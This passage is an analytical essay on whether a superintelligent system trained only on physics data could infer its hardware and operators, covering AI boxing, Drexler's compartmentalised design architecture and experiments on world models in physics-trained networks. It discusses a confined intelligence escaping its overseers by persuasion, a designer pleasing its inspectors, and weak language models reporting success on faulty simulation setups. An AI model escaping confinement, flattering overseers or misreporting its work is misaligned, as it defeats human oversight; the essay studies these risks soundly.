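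From the laws of physics, a system could infer how computers in general might work, but not the details of the computer it runs on. Physics allows computers made of silicon, other semiconductors, vacuum tubes or superconducting circuits, on any suitable planet and at any time over billions of years. Silicon would be a sensible guess, because it is common on rocky planets and makes good switches. But the machine's instruction set, memory layout and network result from decades of commercial decisions. Like the handedness of sugars in living things, they are accidents of history that became fixed. To learn them, the system would need data from the machine or its surroundings, such as a circuit diagram, the timing of its own operations, a log of memory errors or readings from a sensor in the room.

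Learning about the operators is a further step that would require different data. The system might guess from general ideas about evolution that they compete for resources and cooperate with some of their own kind. But to learn what these particular operators believe and what would persuade them, it would need samples of their language or records of how they respond.

Even to do physics, a system has to know some contingent facts, such as that matter obeys the Schrödinger equation and that the universe began almost uniform. But those facts are the same for every observer in the universe. To identify one computer and its operators, the system needs facts specific to one place, and it needs data from that place to learn them.

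### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that very little data would be enough. Arthur Frost adapted it for an animated film in 2024. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, timed so that the changes reach the Earth in sequence. Each change is one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived.

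The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each. Neighbouring cells are similar, so people suspect the grid is a picture. After years of work, two theories survive: the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step by fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first. It fits the theory that the objects have moved slightly, and it rules out the leading automaton theories. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise their equations. By the fifth grid, their predictions are almost exactly right. They have worked out much of the physics of another universe without doing an experiment in it.

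Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not the leading one. It might even think of the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

The formal part of the argument is sound. Yudkowsky relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on the evidence by the rules of probability. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Hutter guesses that a program to simulate known physics would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might be a tenth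 as long. A single grid in the story has 26 times as many bits as the ten-page program. If every bit were new and relevant, one grid would be more than enough to pick out the right laws.

### The falling apple

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a reply in 2023 arguing that most of the bits in a picture are neither new nor relevant. The reply concedes a good deal. One image would rule out a huge number of possible worlds. From two images of a slightly rotated apple, a superintelligence might infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and with three it could begin to study acceleration. But after 20 frames, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, in a dark room, is not much better than the camera on an old Game Boy.

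Gravity is especially hard to discover this way. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two falling apples drop side by side without visibly moving together. To someone who doesn't know about the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than 3 × 10^-12 newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple only about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small because it omits dividing by the apple's mass.) To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

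A superintelligence could also explain the pictures with simpler theories, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, it would have to believe in an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. General relativity would be even harder to justify, because its effects on an apple falling at the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion. Astronomers found evidence for it in a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's pictures were computer graphics, made with software that didn't include relativity.

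Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what "considering" a theory means. titotal takes it to mean giving the theory a fairly high probability, and a few frames of an apple are not enough for that. If it only means coming up with the theory, the claim is plausible. The accelerating spaceship, which titotal offers as a rival to Newton, is close to Einstein's starting idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same to anyone inside a small enough room. A superintelligence that knew the geometry might get from there to Einstein's equations, but it couldn't tell from the apple whether they were true. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about how easily a powerful mind could come up with theories, and titotal has the stronger one about what it takes to choose between them.

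The raw count of bits is also misleading because a theory that predicts a picture has to describe much more than the laws of physics, including the camera, the apple, the lighting and the location. Hutter lists the observer's location and powers of perception among the things a complete theory must specify. Much of the information in a webcam image is therefore about the local scene, such as where the light comes from, what grows there and how the lens works. A developer who wants the system to stay ignorant of its surroundings should worry more about this than about the system rediscovering relativity.

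The developers of a physics-only system supply the laws, so it hardly matters whether a superintelligence could discover them from a falling apple. It matters more whether the system could learn about the developers, and on that question the story supports a weaker conclusion than its moral. The physicists in the story understand the senders' physics within decades, but they begin to guess at the senders' psychology only millennia later, after watching creatures with tentacles move objects around and try to teach them the word for "rock". Yudkowsky also says that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, across all the worlds one thinks possible. For example, a close-up of a falling apple would look much the same whatever language the person holding the camera spoke.

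Once relevant data arrive, however, the people in the story make good use of them. They infer from the simplicity of the lessons that the senders aren't very bright, and they plan how to persuade the senders to let humanity out. They also have half a billion years to think, because that much time passes on Earth during the three days between the senders' first words and humanity's escape. A real system would have far more to work with than two pictures, so titotal doesn't claim that the limits on a system with only two should reassure anyone.

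### The arithmetic of location

Finding one particular thing takes surprisingly few bits. A yes-or-no answer can halve the list of candidates, so picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and picking one star out of 10^23 takes about 76. Hutter, who uses a slightly smaller number of stars, gets 75 bits for the Sun and adds 3 for the Earth among the eight planets. The star, the planet and the person together take about 112 bits, roughly an eighth of what it takes to write down the constants of physics to ten digits each. Specifying the current second among all those in the 14 billion years since the universe began takes another 59 bits.

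Bits help to identify a person only if they distinguish that person from others. The fine-structure constant contains about 32 bits, almost the number needed to identify one person, but they don't help to find anybody because the constant is the same everywhere. In Bayes' rule, it gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two planets, so learning it doesn't change the odds of being on one rather than the other. The same is true of every law. Hartle points out that people can discover the laws of motion only because those laws work the same way in laboratories all over the galaxy. For the same reason, a physicist who knew only the laws couldn't tell which laboratory she was in.

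The small totals also depend on already having a catalogue. Hutter's 75 bits give the Sun's place in a catalogue of all the stars that have ever existed, sorted by when they formed. He assumes that the laws and the initial state would generate this catalogue, and he sets random events aside. If the universe were deterministic and had a simple beginning, a system with unlimited computing power could produce the catalogue and would then need only the 75 bits to locate the Sun.

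Quantum chance makes this impossible, or at least changes what the catalogue contains. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, assumes that the Schrödinger equation always holds and that the universe began in a simple state. The universe then develops into a combination of many realities. In one the Earth forms here, and in another it forms a metre further north. The combination takes very little information to describe, but any single reality takes an enormous amount. Similarly, the set of all numbers between 0 and 1 is easy to define, although a typical member has infinitely many digits that follow no pattern. If Tegmark is right, all the frozen accidents of history become part of an observer's address, which is then far longer than 112 bits. If he is wrong and only one reality exists, the accidents are random outcomes that no system can calculate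 from the laws.

Language depends on accidents of history, so, as Drexler writes, "vocabulary cannot be guessed". There are about 7,000 living languages, so a system with a dictionary of each would need only 13 bits to identify the one its operators speak. Without dictionaries, it would have to learn the words themselves, and even at ten bits per word, a vocabulary of 20,000 words comes to 200,000 bits, which is more than Hutter's ten pages for all of known physics. None of this vocabulary follows from quantum mechanics, but some of it appears in ordinary physics data, in graph labels, file names and comments in simulation code. A developer who wants to keep a system ignorant of people should worry more about this text than about a more precise value for the electron's mass.

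## How far a system that knows only physics could do engineering

Even if developers stripped every graph label and code comment out of their physics data, they would still have to tell the system what to build. An order for a better aircraft, medicine or machine contains information about the people who placed it and where they will use it. The value of a physics-only system therefore depends on how much engineering it can do from orders that contain little of this information.

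### Keeping the designers away from the customers

Drexler's answer, in an appendix on superintelligent engineering, is to divide the system into specialists, as an engineering firm divides work among departments. Each specialist knows only what its job requires.

An order begins with a "chat-and-sketch-bot", which discusses the job with users in words and drawings. It has knowledge of their language, their preferences and the vocabulary of one branch of engineering. It passes annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria to a specification generator, which turns them into a formal, "essentially physical" description of the task. Another component translates in the opposite direction. If requirements conflict or no design could meet them, it reports this in a form the bot can explain to the user.

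The engineering takes place behind this interface. Design generators propose candidates, and design evaluators score them against the physical constraints, using a simulation server to predict how each would behave. The cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough. If the design is also new, a curator stores it in a catalogue, in a compact form with adjustable dimensions, for the generators to use in later jobs. Every specialist can start each job from the same saved state, so the catalogue may be the only part of the system that accumulates information from one job to the next.

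The bot needs a model of people, because it has to work out what they mean. The specification generator needs less. It might have to know that a "quiet" fan stays below a certain number of decibels, which is a fact about human ears, but it doesn't have to know how to persuade anyone. The generators, evaluators and simulation server need no facts about people if the specification is complete. The catalogue is a harder case, because the curator selects designs only for novelty and performance, but each design began as somebody's request, so after some years the catalogue would record what users had wanted to make.

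The system as a whole therefore contains a human model, but in a component that does no engineering. A physics-only system could make up the rest of the architecture, and it would get its information about the outside world mainly from the specification.

### An order for a heat sink

A heat sink is a piece of finned metal that carries heat away from an electronic component. A modest one, cooled by still air, might have this specification.

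| Line in the specification | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Heat enters at 30 watts through a flat square 3 centimetres wide | The makers have small, flat devices that turn power into heat |
| The metal must stay at or below 85 °C | The devices fail at a temperature that most metals would survive |
| The surrounding gas is about four-fifths nitrogen and one-fifth oxygen, at 35 °C and sea-level pressure | The makers' atmosphere, whose free oxygen suggests living things |
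| Gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared | The surface gravity of their planet |
| The material is aluminium, with fins at least 1 millimetre thick | A metal they can obtain, and a limit of their tools |
| The outer edges are rounded | Perhaps that something soft handles the part |

Someone who knows the physics can hide much of this. Air between the fins warms, rises and draws cooler air in below. The strength of this flow depends on a single pure number, the Rayleigh number:

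Ra = gβΔT L³ / (να).

Here g is gravity, ΔT is how much hotter the fins are than the air, and L is their height. The other symbols describe the gas: β is how much it expands per degree, and ν and α are how quickly momentum and heat spread through it. For thin upright fins at a uniform temperature, a standard textbook result gives the gap between fins that removes the most heat from a given space:

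gap / L ≈ 2.7 / Ra^(1/4).

If the fins are 10 centimetres tall, the Rayleigh number is about 3 million and the best gap is about a fifteenth of the height, or just under 7 millimetres. A designer needs only the Rayleigh number to choose the gap. On a planet with twice the gravity and the same air, fins about a fifth shorter would have the same Rayleigh number, so the system can't work out the gravity from that number.

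This is the same method as removing the units from the constants of physics, and it works well here because one effect dominates. But a real heat sink also radiates heat and conducts it along the fins, and each further effect adds another number to the specification. With enough of these numbers, a system that knew the properties of real gases and metals could begin to work out the temperature, pressure and gravity. The rounded edges do almost nothing for the cooling, so a capable system could also infer that they are there for a reason outside the physics it was given.

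Developers can also hide their real orders among random ones. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes a neural network that determines where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. Its training set contains 2.2 million optimised structures with random shapes, loads and supports, so it includes no particular bridge or bracket. *OAT3D* (2026) extends the method to three dimensions. It produces a raw design 45 times as fast as direct optimisation, but only 3.65 times as fast if the result has to be about as stiff. Either network could serve as a design generator in Drexler's scheme while containing almost no information about its makers. But somebody has to express the problem in numbers before either network can solve it.

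### Faster processors and the cost of ignorance

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks very little engineering can be put into that form. He was responding to the forum post *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, which argued that developers could confine an AI to carefully chosen data with "no performance penalty". The post adopted the alternate-universe test for choosing that data. Its author also considered human technology a reasonably safe subject, comparable to Go.

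Byrnes objected that these two positions contradict each other. He argued that the chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, as would the clothing industry if people lived underwater. His main example was an AI asked for faster processors. It would need to know in great detail how current chip factories work, what other tools are available and how compilers translate programs for the chip. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working processor, and preferably a conversation about the trade-offs. A fully general AI could also design the new factories, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Byrnes thought that only "a few extremely narrow slices" of this work would be the same under other laws of physics.

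His opponent admitted that this might be a big concern, but said it was still worth collecting data on how much a confined AI could do. That is a reasonable answer, although it means giving up the claim that there is no penalty.

AI agents have since designed processors, and their results mostly support Byrnes. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent built on general-purpose language models that took a small processor from written requirements to the layout file a factory would need. It produced several versions in 12 hours. The best ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, a little short of the 1.6 requested, and roughly matched a low-end laptop chip from 2011.

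The user's only instructions were 219 words long, which was enough because the agent already knew, or could look up, a great deal about human technology. The instructions name an instruction set, a speed test and a suite of layout software, each of which relies on many human conventions. The agent also had manuals, a simulator and a compiler. For the multiplier, it chose a fast design that skilled chip designers know well but the instructions never mentioned. A system that knew only physics would have needed all of this explained.

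The example also weakens one part of Byrnes's argument. The agent did not need to know how a chip factory works because it used a process design kit, a set of files describing what shapes a manufacturing process can produce and how the resulting circuits will behave. Chip companies routinely use such kits to separate design from manufacturing. This is close to what Drexler proposed, and it shows that some knowledge of factories can be reduced to a technical summary. The summary fails the alternate-universe test because it still describes how the builders make their computers, but it contains very little about how they think.

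### A rough measure of the penalty

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that gives some idea of how much broader knowledge helps. The comparison used a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that surgeons expand with a balloon to hold an artery open. The aim was to reduce the strain in the bends of the mesh. The expanded stent had to be at least as wide inside as the original, and it could not shorten more during expansion or use more metal. The reasons for these limits are medical, but a program can apply them as geometric constraints.

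Each method was allowed 15 simulations of about two hours each. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which could adjust about 1,650 values in the design, cut the strain measure by 32 per cent. Tosca is an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface, and it has no general knowledge of stents or other subjects. It cut the strain measure by 10 per cent and then made no further improvement.

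The gap between 10 and 32 per cent probably overstates how much a system loses by knowing only physics. Tosca adjusts a shape in small steps, whereas the language model could change the whole part's proportions and write its own code to analyse the results. The model's first idea came from prior knowledge, but after that it relied on the simulations. When Starostina and colleagues shuffled the results among the bends, it no longer aimed its changes at the bends that were actually under most strain. Much of its useful prior knowledge may also have been mechanics, which a physics-only system would have. A cleaner test would compare two equally capable models, one of them trained only on physics.

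The penalty also seems to depend on the task. On a simpler problem, a single bend with four adjustable values, a good conventional optimiser was competitive with the language models. Ignorance probably matters least where people have already reduced a problem to a few numbers. The stent required some of that human work too, and a person wrote the simulation set-up because weaker language models accepted faulty ones and reported success. In Drexler's scheme the specification generator does this job, so it needs enough information about the real situation to detect when the physical description is wrong.

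### Designing a thing and getting it built

Most of the human knowledge on Byrnes's list, such as how to buy land and deal with suppliers, is needed for construction, so a developer might hope to leave that to people and have the AI only design. Drexler's later essay *The Platform* divides the work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. A physics-only system could do the design and whatever part of the development it can carry out in simulation.

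Alignment researchers have argued over whether this division makes a system safe, using a fusion rocket as the example. One side holds that an AI able to build the rocket would be dangerous because it would have to steer real events towards a goal. In this view, an AI that only designed the rocket from general principles could judge its designs in an imagined world and would not need to care what happened in the real one. The other side replies that a good design must not explode when people build it, so the designer has to consider weaknesses in the metal that real factories will produce. Existing simulations may also be too poor for a fusion rocket, and the AI would then have to act in the world by running experiments.

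Each argument is sound for a different kind of product. For a heat sink, the imagined world can be a few equations about air and metal. For a fusion rocket, it would have to be much closer to the real world, although it could still leave out the politicians who might block construction. A physics-only designer could work in such a world without a model of humans, but it would have a lot of information about its makers' factories.

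Designs also tend to do worse in more realistic simulations. Starostina and colleagues took an earlier stent from the same model, which had reduced the strain measure by 25 per cent compared with the original, and tested it in a more detailed simulation that included crimping the stent onto its balloon. The reduction fell to 14 per cent. To close such gaps, engineers eventually have to test real objects and report the results back. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a step towards this. Its agents tested processor designs on a reprogrammable chip and used the measurements to improve them, while a human set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

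Reports from the real world improve the system's designs but also give it knowledge beyond physics. A list of heat sinks that failed because of dust, salt or rough handling would help it improve the next one, but would also describe the places where people use heat sinks.

### From circuits to strategy

Drexler concedes at the end of his appendix that a system that followed his template could still pose unacceptable risks, because ways of reasoning from ends to means form a continuum, and "that continuum embraces both circuit design and strategic planning".

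The cycle at the centre of his architecture shows why. A generator proposes something, a simulator predicts the result, an evaluator scores it, and the search continues. The same search produces a circuit if the simulator predicts voltages, or a business strategy if it predicts how a rival company will react to a price cut. A physics-only system would lack the second simulator, but training it to design complex machines could make it very good at the search. If it later acquired a model of people, it might already have most of the other skills it needed to plan against them. The restriction to physics would therefore have to hold for as long as the system was in use, including whenever it received a new order or a report of a failed part.

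Four years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presented much the same architecture but no longer relied on the AI's ignorance. Drexler accepted that tight limits on knowledge could restrict what an AI can do, but pointed out that some tasks need broad knowledge. A translation program, for example, benefits from knowing about sport, history and human motives, yet it only turns one text into another. He now wanted design systems to use models of what people approve and disapprove of, so that they would include the features users expect and reject plans with bad side effects. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks such as designing urban transport. Kumar and Garrabrant used the example of a transit system to argue the opposite, because a designer that knows what its inspectors like may try to please them.

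In this version, safety comes from the limits of the task. A design job has a fixed budget and a goal bounded in space and time, and developers select components that do the job efficiently, so activity outside the task counts against a component. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also relies on structured workflows to steer very capable AI. If this approach works, it works for systems that know about people, so there is much less reason to restrict an AI to physics. If it fails, the system already has, in its models of human approval, the knowledge that his earlier design kept from the engineers.

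Recent engineering systems still divide the work among agents, but the language models behind them have learned from human text, so the agents know more than physics. In *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025), one agent takes requirements in plain language, and others model, verify and optimise the design. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) has a planner that turns what the user wants into modelling steps. Its agents can read the results of the physics checks but cannot alter them, which protects the checks however much the agents know.

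A developer who insisted on keeping a system ignorant of everything but physics could still get useful engineering work from it. It could shape a bracket or space the fins of a heat sink, while people wrote the specifications, interpreted the results and arranged production. It would be least useful for open-ended requests such as Byrnes's faster processor, where much of the work is finding out what to ask for. It also couldn't tell what its designs were for, so it would work on a weapon part as readily as on a stent. If people found writing the specifications too slow and gave that job to a general-purpose AI, the physics-only system would remain ignorant but would take its instructions from an AI that knew about both people and machines.

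## Experiments on what models trained on physical data learn

A physics-only system must learn some physics to do useful engineering, and a network that predicts measurements well may not have learned any. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that its orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton's law of gravity yields the same ellipses, but it also applies to tides and falling apples. Training usually rewards a network only for predicting the next item in its data, and Kepler's knowledge would be enough to do that for planets. Since 2025, several groups have trained networks on simulated planets, fluids and particles and then examined what the networks had learned.

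### A testable definition of a world model

Researchers don't agree on what a world model is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with finite computing power. The team expects a universal world model to handle every kind of sensory data, and the networks described below fall far short of that. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition, which is useful because experiments can test whether a network meets it.

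Their world model consists of a set of possible states, Φ, and a map φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the board those moves produce. Two games that reach the same board by different moves are in the same state. For a planet, the input is a list of past positions, and the state consists of the masses of the planet and its star, their relative position and their relative velocity. A question belongs to the world model if its answer y depends on the input only through the state:

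y = g(φ(x)), for some function g.

The pieces on the board show which player has more of them, but they no longer show in which corner the first moves were made.

The world in this definition can be very small. One of the test worlds is a row of five positions where a marker moves left or right. A network can therefore have a world model in this sense without containing any information about the real world.

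### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when limited data fit several rules. A network that has learned a world model should tend towards rules that depend on the state of the system it models. Vafa and colleagues devised a test for this tendency, called an inductive bias probe.

The researchers begin by choosing the world model they want to test for. They then invent many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state. For Othello, they assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random and give that label to every list of moves that leads to it. They train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset, a step known as fine-tuning, and have each copy label inputs from outside its dataset. These labels are neither right nor wrong, because a small dataset is compatible with many rules. The researchers look instead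 at the pattern across all the copies. If the network sorts its inputs by state, a copy should give the same label to two inputs in the same state, while inputs in different states should often get different labels. Two scores measure this:

respects state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

A network that answered 0 to everything would score perfectly on respecting state and zero on distinguishing it, so the researchers need both measures. When the answers are continuous, they compare the network's pattern with that of a reference learner, a simple program given the true state as input.

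### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's law of gravity. Each system had between one and ten planets, and the stars varied tenfold in mass. They recorded positions once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the rest. They then trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences of positions, or about 20 billion tokens (the units a network reads).

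The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. The network's mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

The probe gave a very different result. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers that were simple functions of the Newtonian state. After fine-tuning, the network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

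They also tested whether the network had learned the force itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The researchers first fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To find out what rule it was following, they analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples.

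| Sample | Formula for the force | What the force depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Distance and the star's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | The planet's mass |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | The planet's mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Distance and the planet's mass |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | The star's mass |

These formulas are meaningless as physics, and three of them don't contain the distance. The search could find the right law, because it recovered Newton's formula from the reference learner's predictions in all five samples. A simpler version of the experiment, with two bodies of similar mass in each system, also failed, producing a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

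The Othello networks give a clue to what such models learn instead. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal. They had kept only as much of the board state as they needed to predict a legal next move. A network that predicts planets' positions may likewise keep only what it needs to predict the next one, which need not include the force.

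The researchers also gave a small version of the force test to three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit and the forces at ten of them, with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Evidently a model can be trained on a great deal of physics text, including Newton's law, and still fail to recognise a case of that law.

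### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design and corrected it in three steps, without writing the law of gravity into the network.

Liu and colleagues started with the way positions entered the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, as a language model treats words. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two bins, so the network had to learn from the data which places are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so. The best linear readout of a coordinate, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, had an R² of only 0.86. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance reliably can't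 learn an inverse-square law.

More data improves the map, but slowly. In a simplified test with V bins and D training tokens, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using plain numbers instead of bins removes this problem, but small errors then grow as the network uses its own predictions as input to predict many steps ahead. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the star or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

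The improved network predicted orbits as Kepler did, from their geometry, when it could see the last 100 positions. A linear readout recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers cut the network's memory to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

They chose two positions because Newton's mechanics needs no more than that. For a short time step Δt,

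r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path by the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with a long record of positions can fit a curve through them and extend it. A network with only two positions has hardly any curve to fit, and the easiest way to predict well is to calculate the bend.

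These changes were small, but the choice of two positions came from knowing the answer. A developer who chose the memory length by accuracy alone would have picked a longer one, because the Keplerian networks predicted long stretches of orbit better. The star also had the same mass in every simulation, so the Newtonian network can't have learned how the force depends on the star's mass. Finally, a linear readout shows that a network's internal values contain the force, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the state when it learns a new task.

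### Whether the law was there before the test

The difference matters because the original network may also have encoded the force. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspected that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size and left its parameters unchanged. A linear readout from one of the deeper layers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, across 50 tests outside the range of the training data. The correlation was 0.45 for a readout from the raw positions, so much of the accuracy came from the network's computation. After full fine-tuning on forces, the correlation fell to 0.05.

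Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could reduce its error on such data without tracking speed or distance, and the internal values that had represented them deteriorated. This explanation fits the fine-tuning on our own solar system, which has one star, but it fits the five strange formulas less well because they came from a larger set of systems with stars of many masses.

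Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original networks predicted badly, and energy readouts from their unchanged parameters were off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. An inspector who saw only the 18 per cent figure would have wrongly concluded that the original networks had learned the physics.

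Readouts have a weakness too, because they can find a physical quantity even in a network that was never trained. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) demonstrates this with a pendulum. Bao trained networks on video of a swinging pendulum and searched their internal values for a quantity that stays constant during each swing, as energy does. In three trained networks, the best candidate's correlation with the energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. But in six untrained networks with random parameters, the correlation went as high as 0.908. A pendulum is so simple that any network that retains its angle and speed, even in scrambled form, also retains its energy.

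Bao therefore added a test of cause and effect. When the trained networks predicted 50 frames without seeing new video, the energy-like quantity drifted, although it should have stayed constant. Pushing it back towards its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3 per cent in all three networks, while random corrections of the same kind usually increased it a lot. The effect is small, and in one network a few random corrections reduced the error more, but the result suggests that the networks had learned something like the conservation of energy and then violated it in their own predictions.

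These studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, not far from the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues measured in networks with a long memory. Both groups found that a network trained only to predict orbits contains an approximate version of the force. But Vafa and colleagues showed that such a network doesn't reliably use the force when it learns something new. It would have to do so to meet the working definition of a world model as something usable for new questions.

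### Models trained on many kinds of physics

A network trained on many kinds of physics, rather than only on orbits, might rely less on shortcuts that work for only one kind. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five designs of physics foundation model in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* Their benchmark covers eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, swirling fluids and chemical patterns that spread and split. For each design, they compared three sizes of pretrained model with a version that had no pretraining, and they tried three mixtures of training data. Each model received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

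The researchers tested a grid of 25 conditions, only three of which appeared in training. The grid varied the complexity of the starting pattern and how much the system changed between frames, which the researchers controlled by skipping more or fewer frames of the same simulation. Skipping frames is a good test of whether a model has learned a law, because the equation stays the same. A model that had learned it would only have to work out the new time step from the frames it was given.

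When the time step left the training range, the median error was 1.9 times as large as under familiar conditions, and in the hardest conditions it was seven to eight times as large. Unfamiliar starting patterns increased the error less, by a median factor of 1.3. Some models did worst on swirling fluids and others on waves, even under the conditions they had trained on.

More complex training data, pretraining and larger models helped only in some cases. Adding more complex examples to the training mixture slightly reduced the error at unfamiliar time steps, from 0.436 to 0.424 on a scale where 0 is perfect. It reduced the error under familiar conditions by a larger proportion, so the gap between the two widened. In 15 of the 40 combinations of design and dynamics, pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Larger models were usually better, but about a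 quarter of them did worse than the small version. Chu and colleagues describe the models as "conditional rather than universal generalists".

Yet at least one such model seems to contain something more general. *Physics Steering* reports an experiment on Walrus, the foundation model trained partly on the Well. The researchers recorded Walrus's internal values during simulations of fluids with and without vortices, averaged the values for each group and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the internal values while Walrus predicted a smooth flow made vortices appear, and subtracting it while Walrus predicted a flow with vortices made them fade. The researchers also applied the same difference to a simulated chemical reaction, in which no fluid rotates, and drifting spots turned into spirals.

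A model that had only memorised particular simulations probably couldn't do this. But the researchers had to intervene strongly to create a vortex in a flow that was far from forming one, and the pressure and velocity then became unphysical. They can't tell whether Walrus was simulating a vortex or only producing an image that looked like one. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), another study of Walrus, warns that people who search a model for familiar concepts may project their own expectations onto it.

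*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that video models spread information about an object's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, and that this information had almost no overlap with the information the models used for tests of intuitive physics. These results give little support to the idea that networks learn a physics engine in which one small set of numbers records how an object moves and every calculation uses it.

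### Answers about a changed law

Someone who understands gravity can work out what would happen if it pushed instead of pulled. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, tested which built-in structure a network needs to predict this correctly. They trained networks on three bodies that attract one another and then reversed the sign of gravity.

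They tried two kinds of structure. In the first kind of network, training produces a formula for the energy, and the network moves the bodies by a rule that nearly conserves it. The other structure fixes the role of G, the strength of gravity, in the force on each body:

Fᵢ = −G ∂U/∂qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the position of body i, and U is a function of all the positions that the network learns from examples. If G changes sign, every force automatically reverses. The researchers built networks with each structure alone, with both, and with neither, and ran them for 2,000 steps, a hundred times as long as the training examples.

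| Built-in structure | Energy error, as a multiple of the starting energy | Follows reversed gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | More than 10,000 | No |
| Energy conservation | 3.9 | No |
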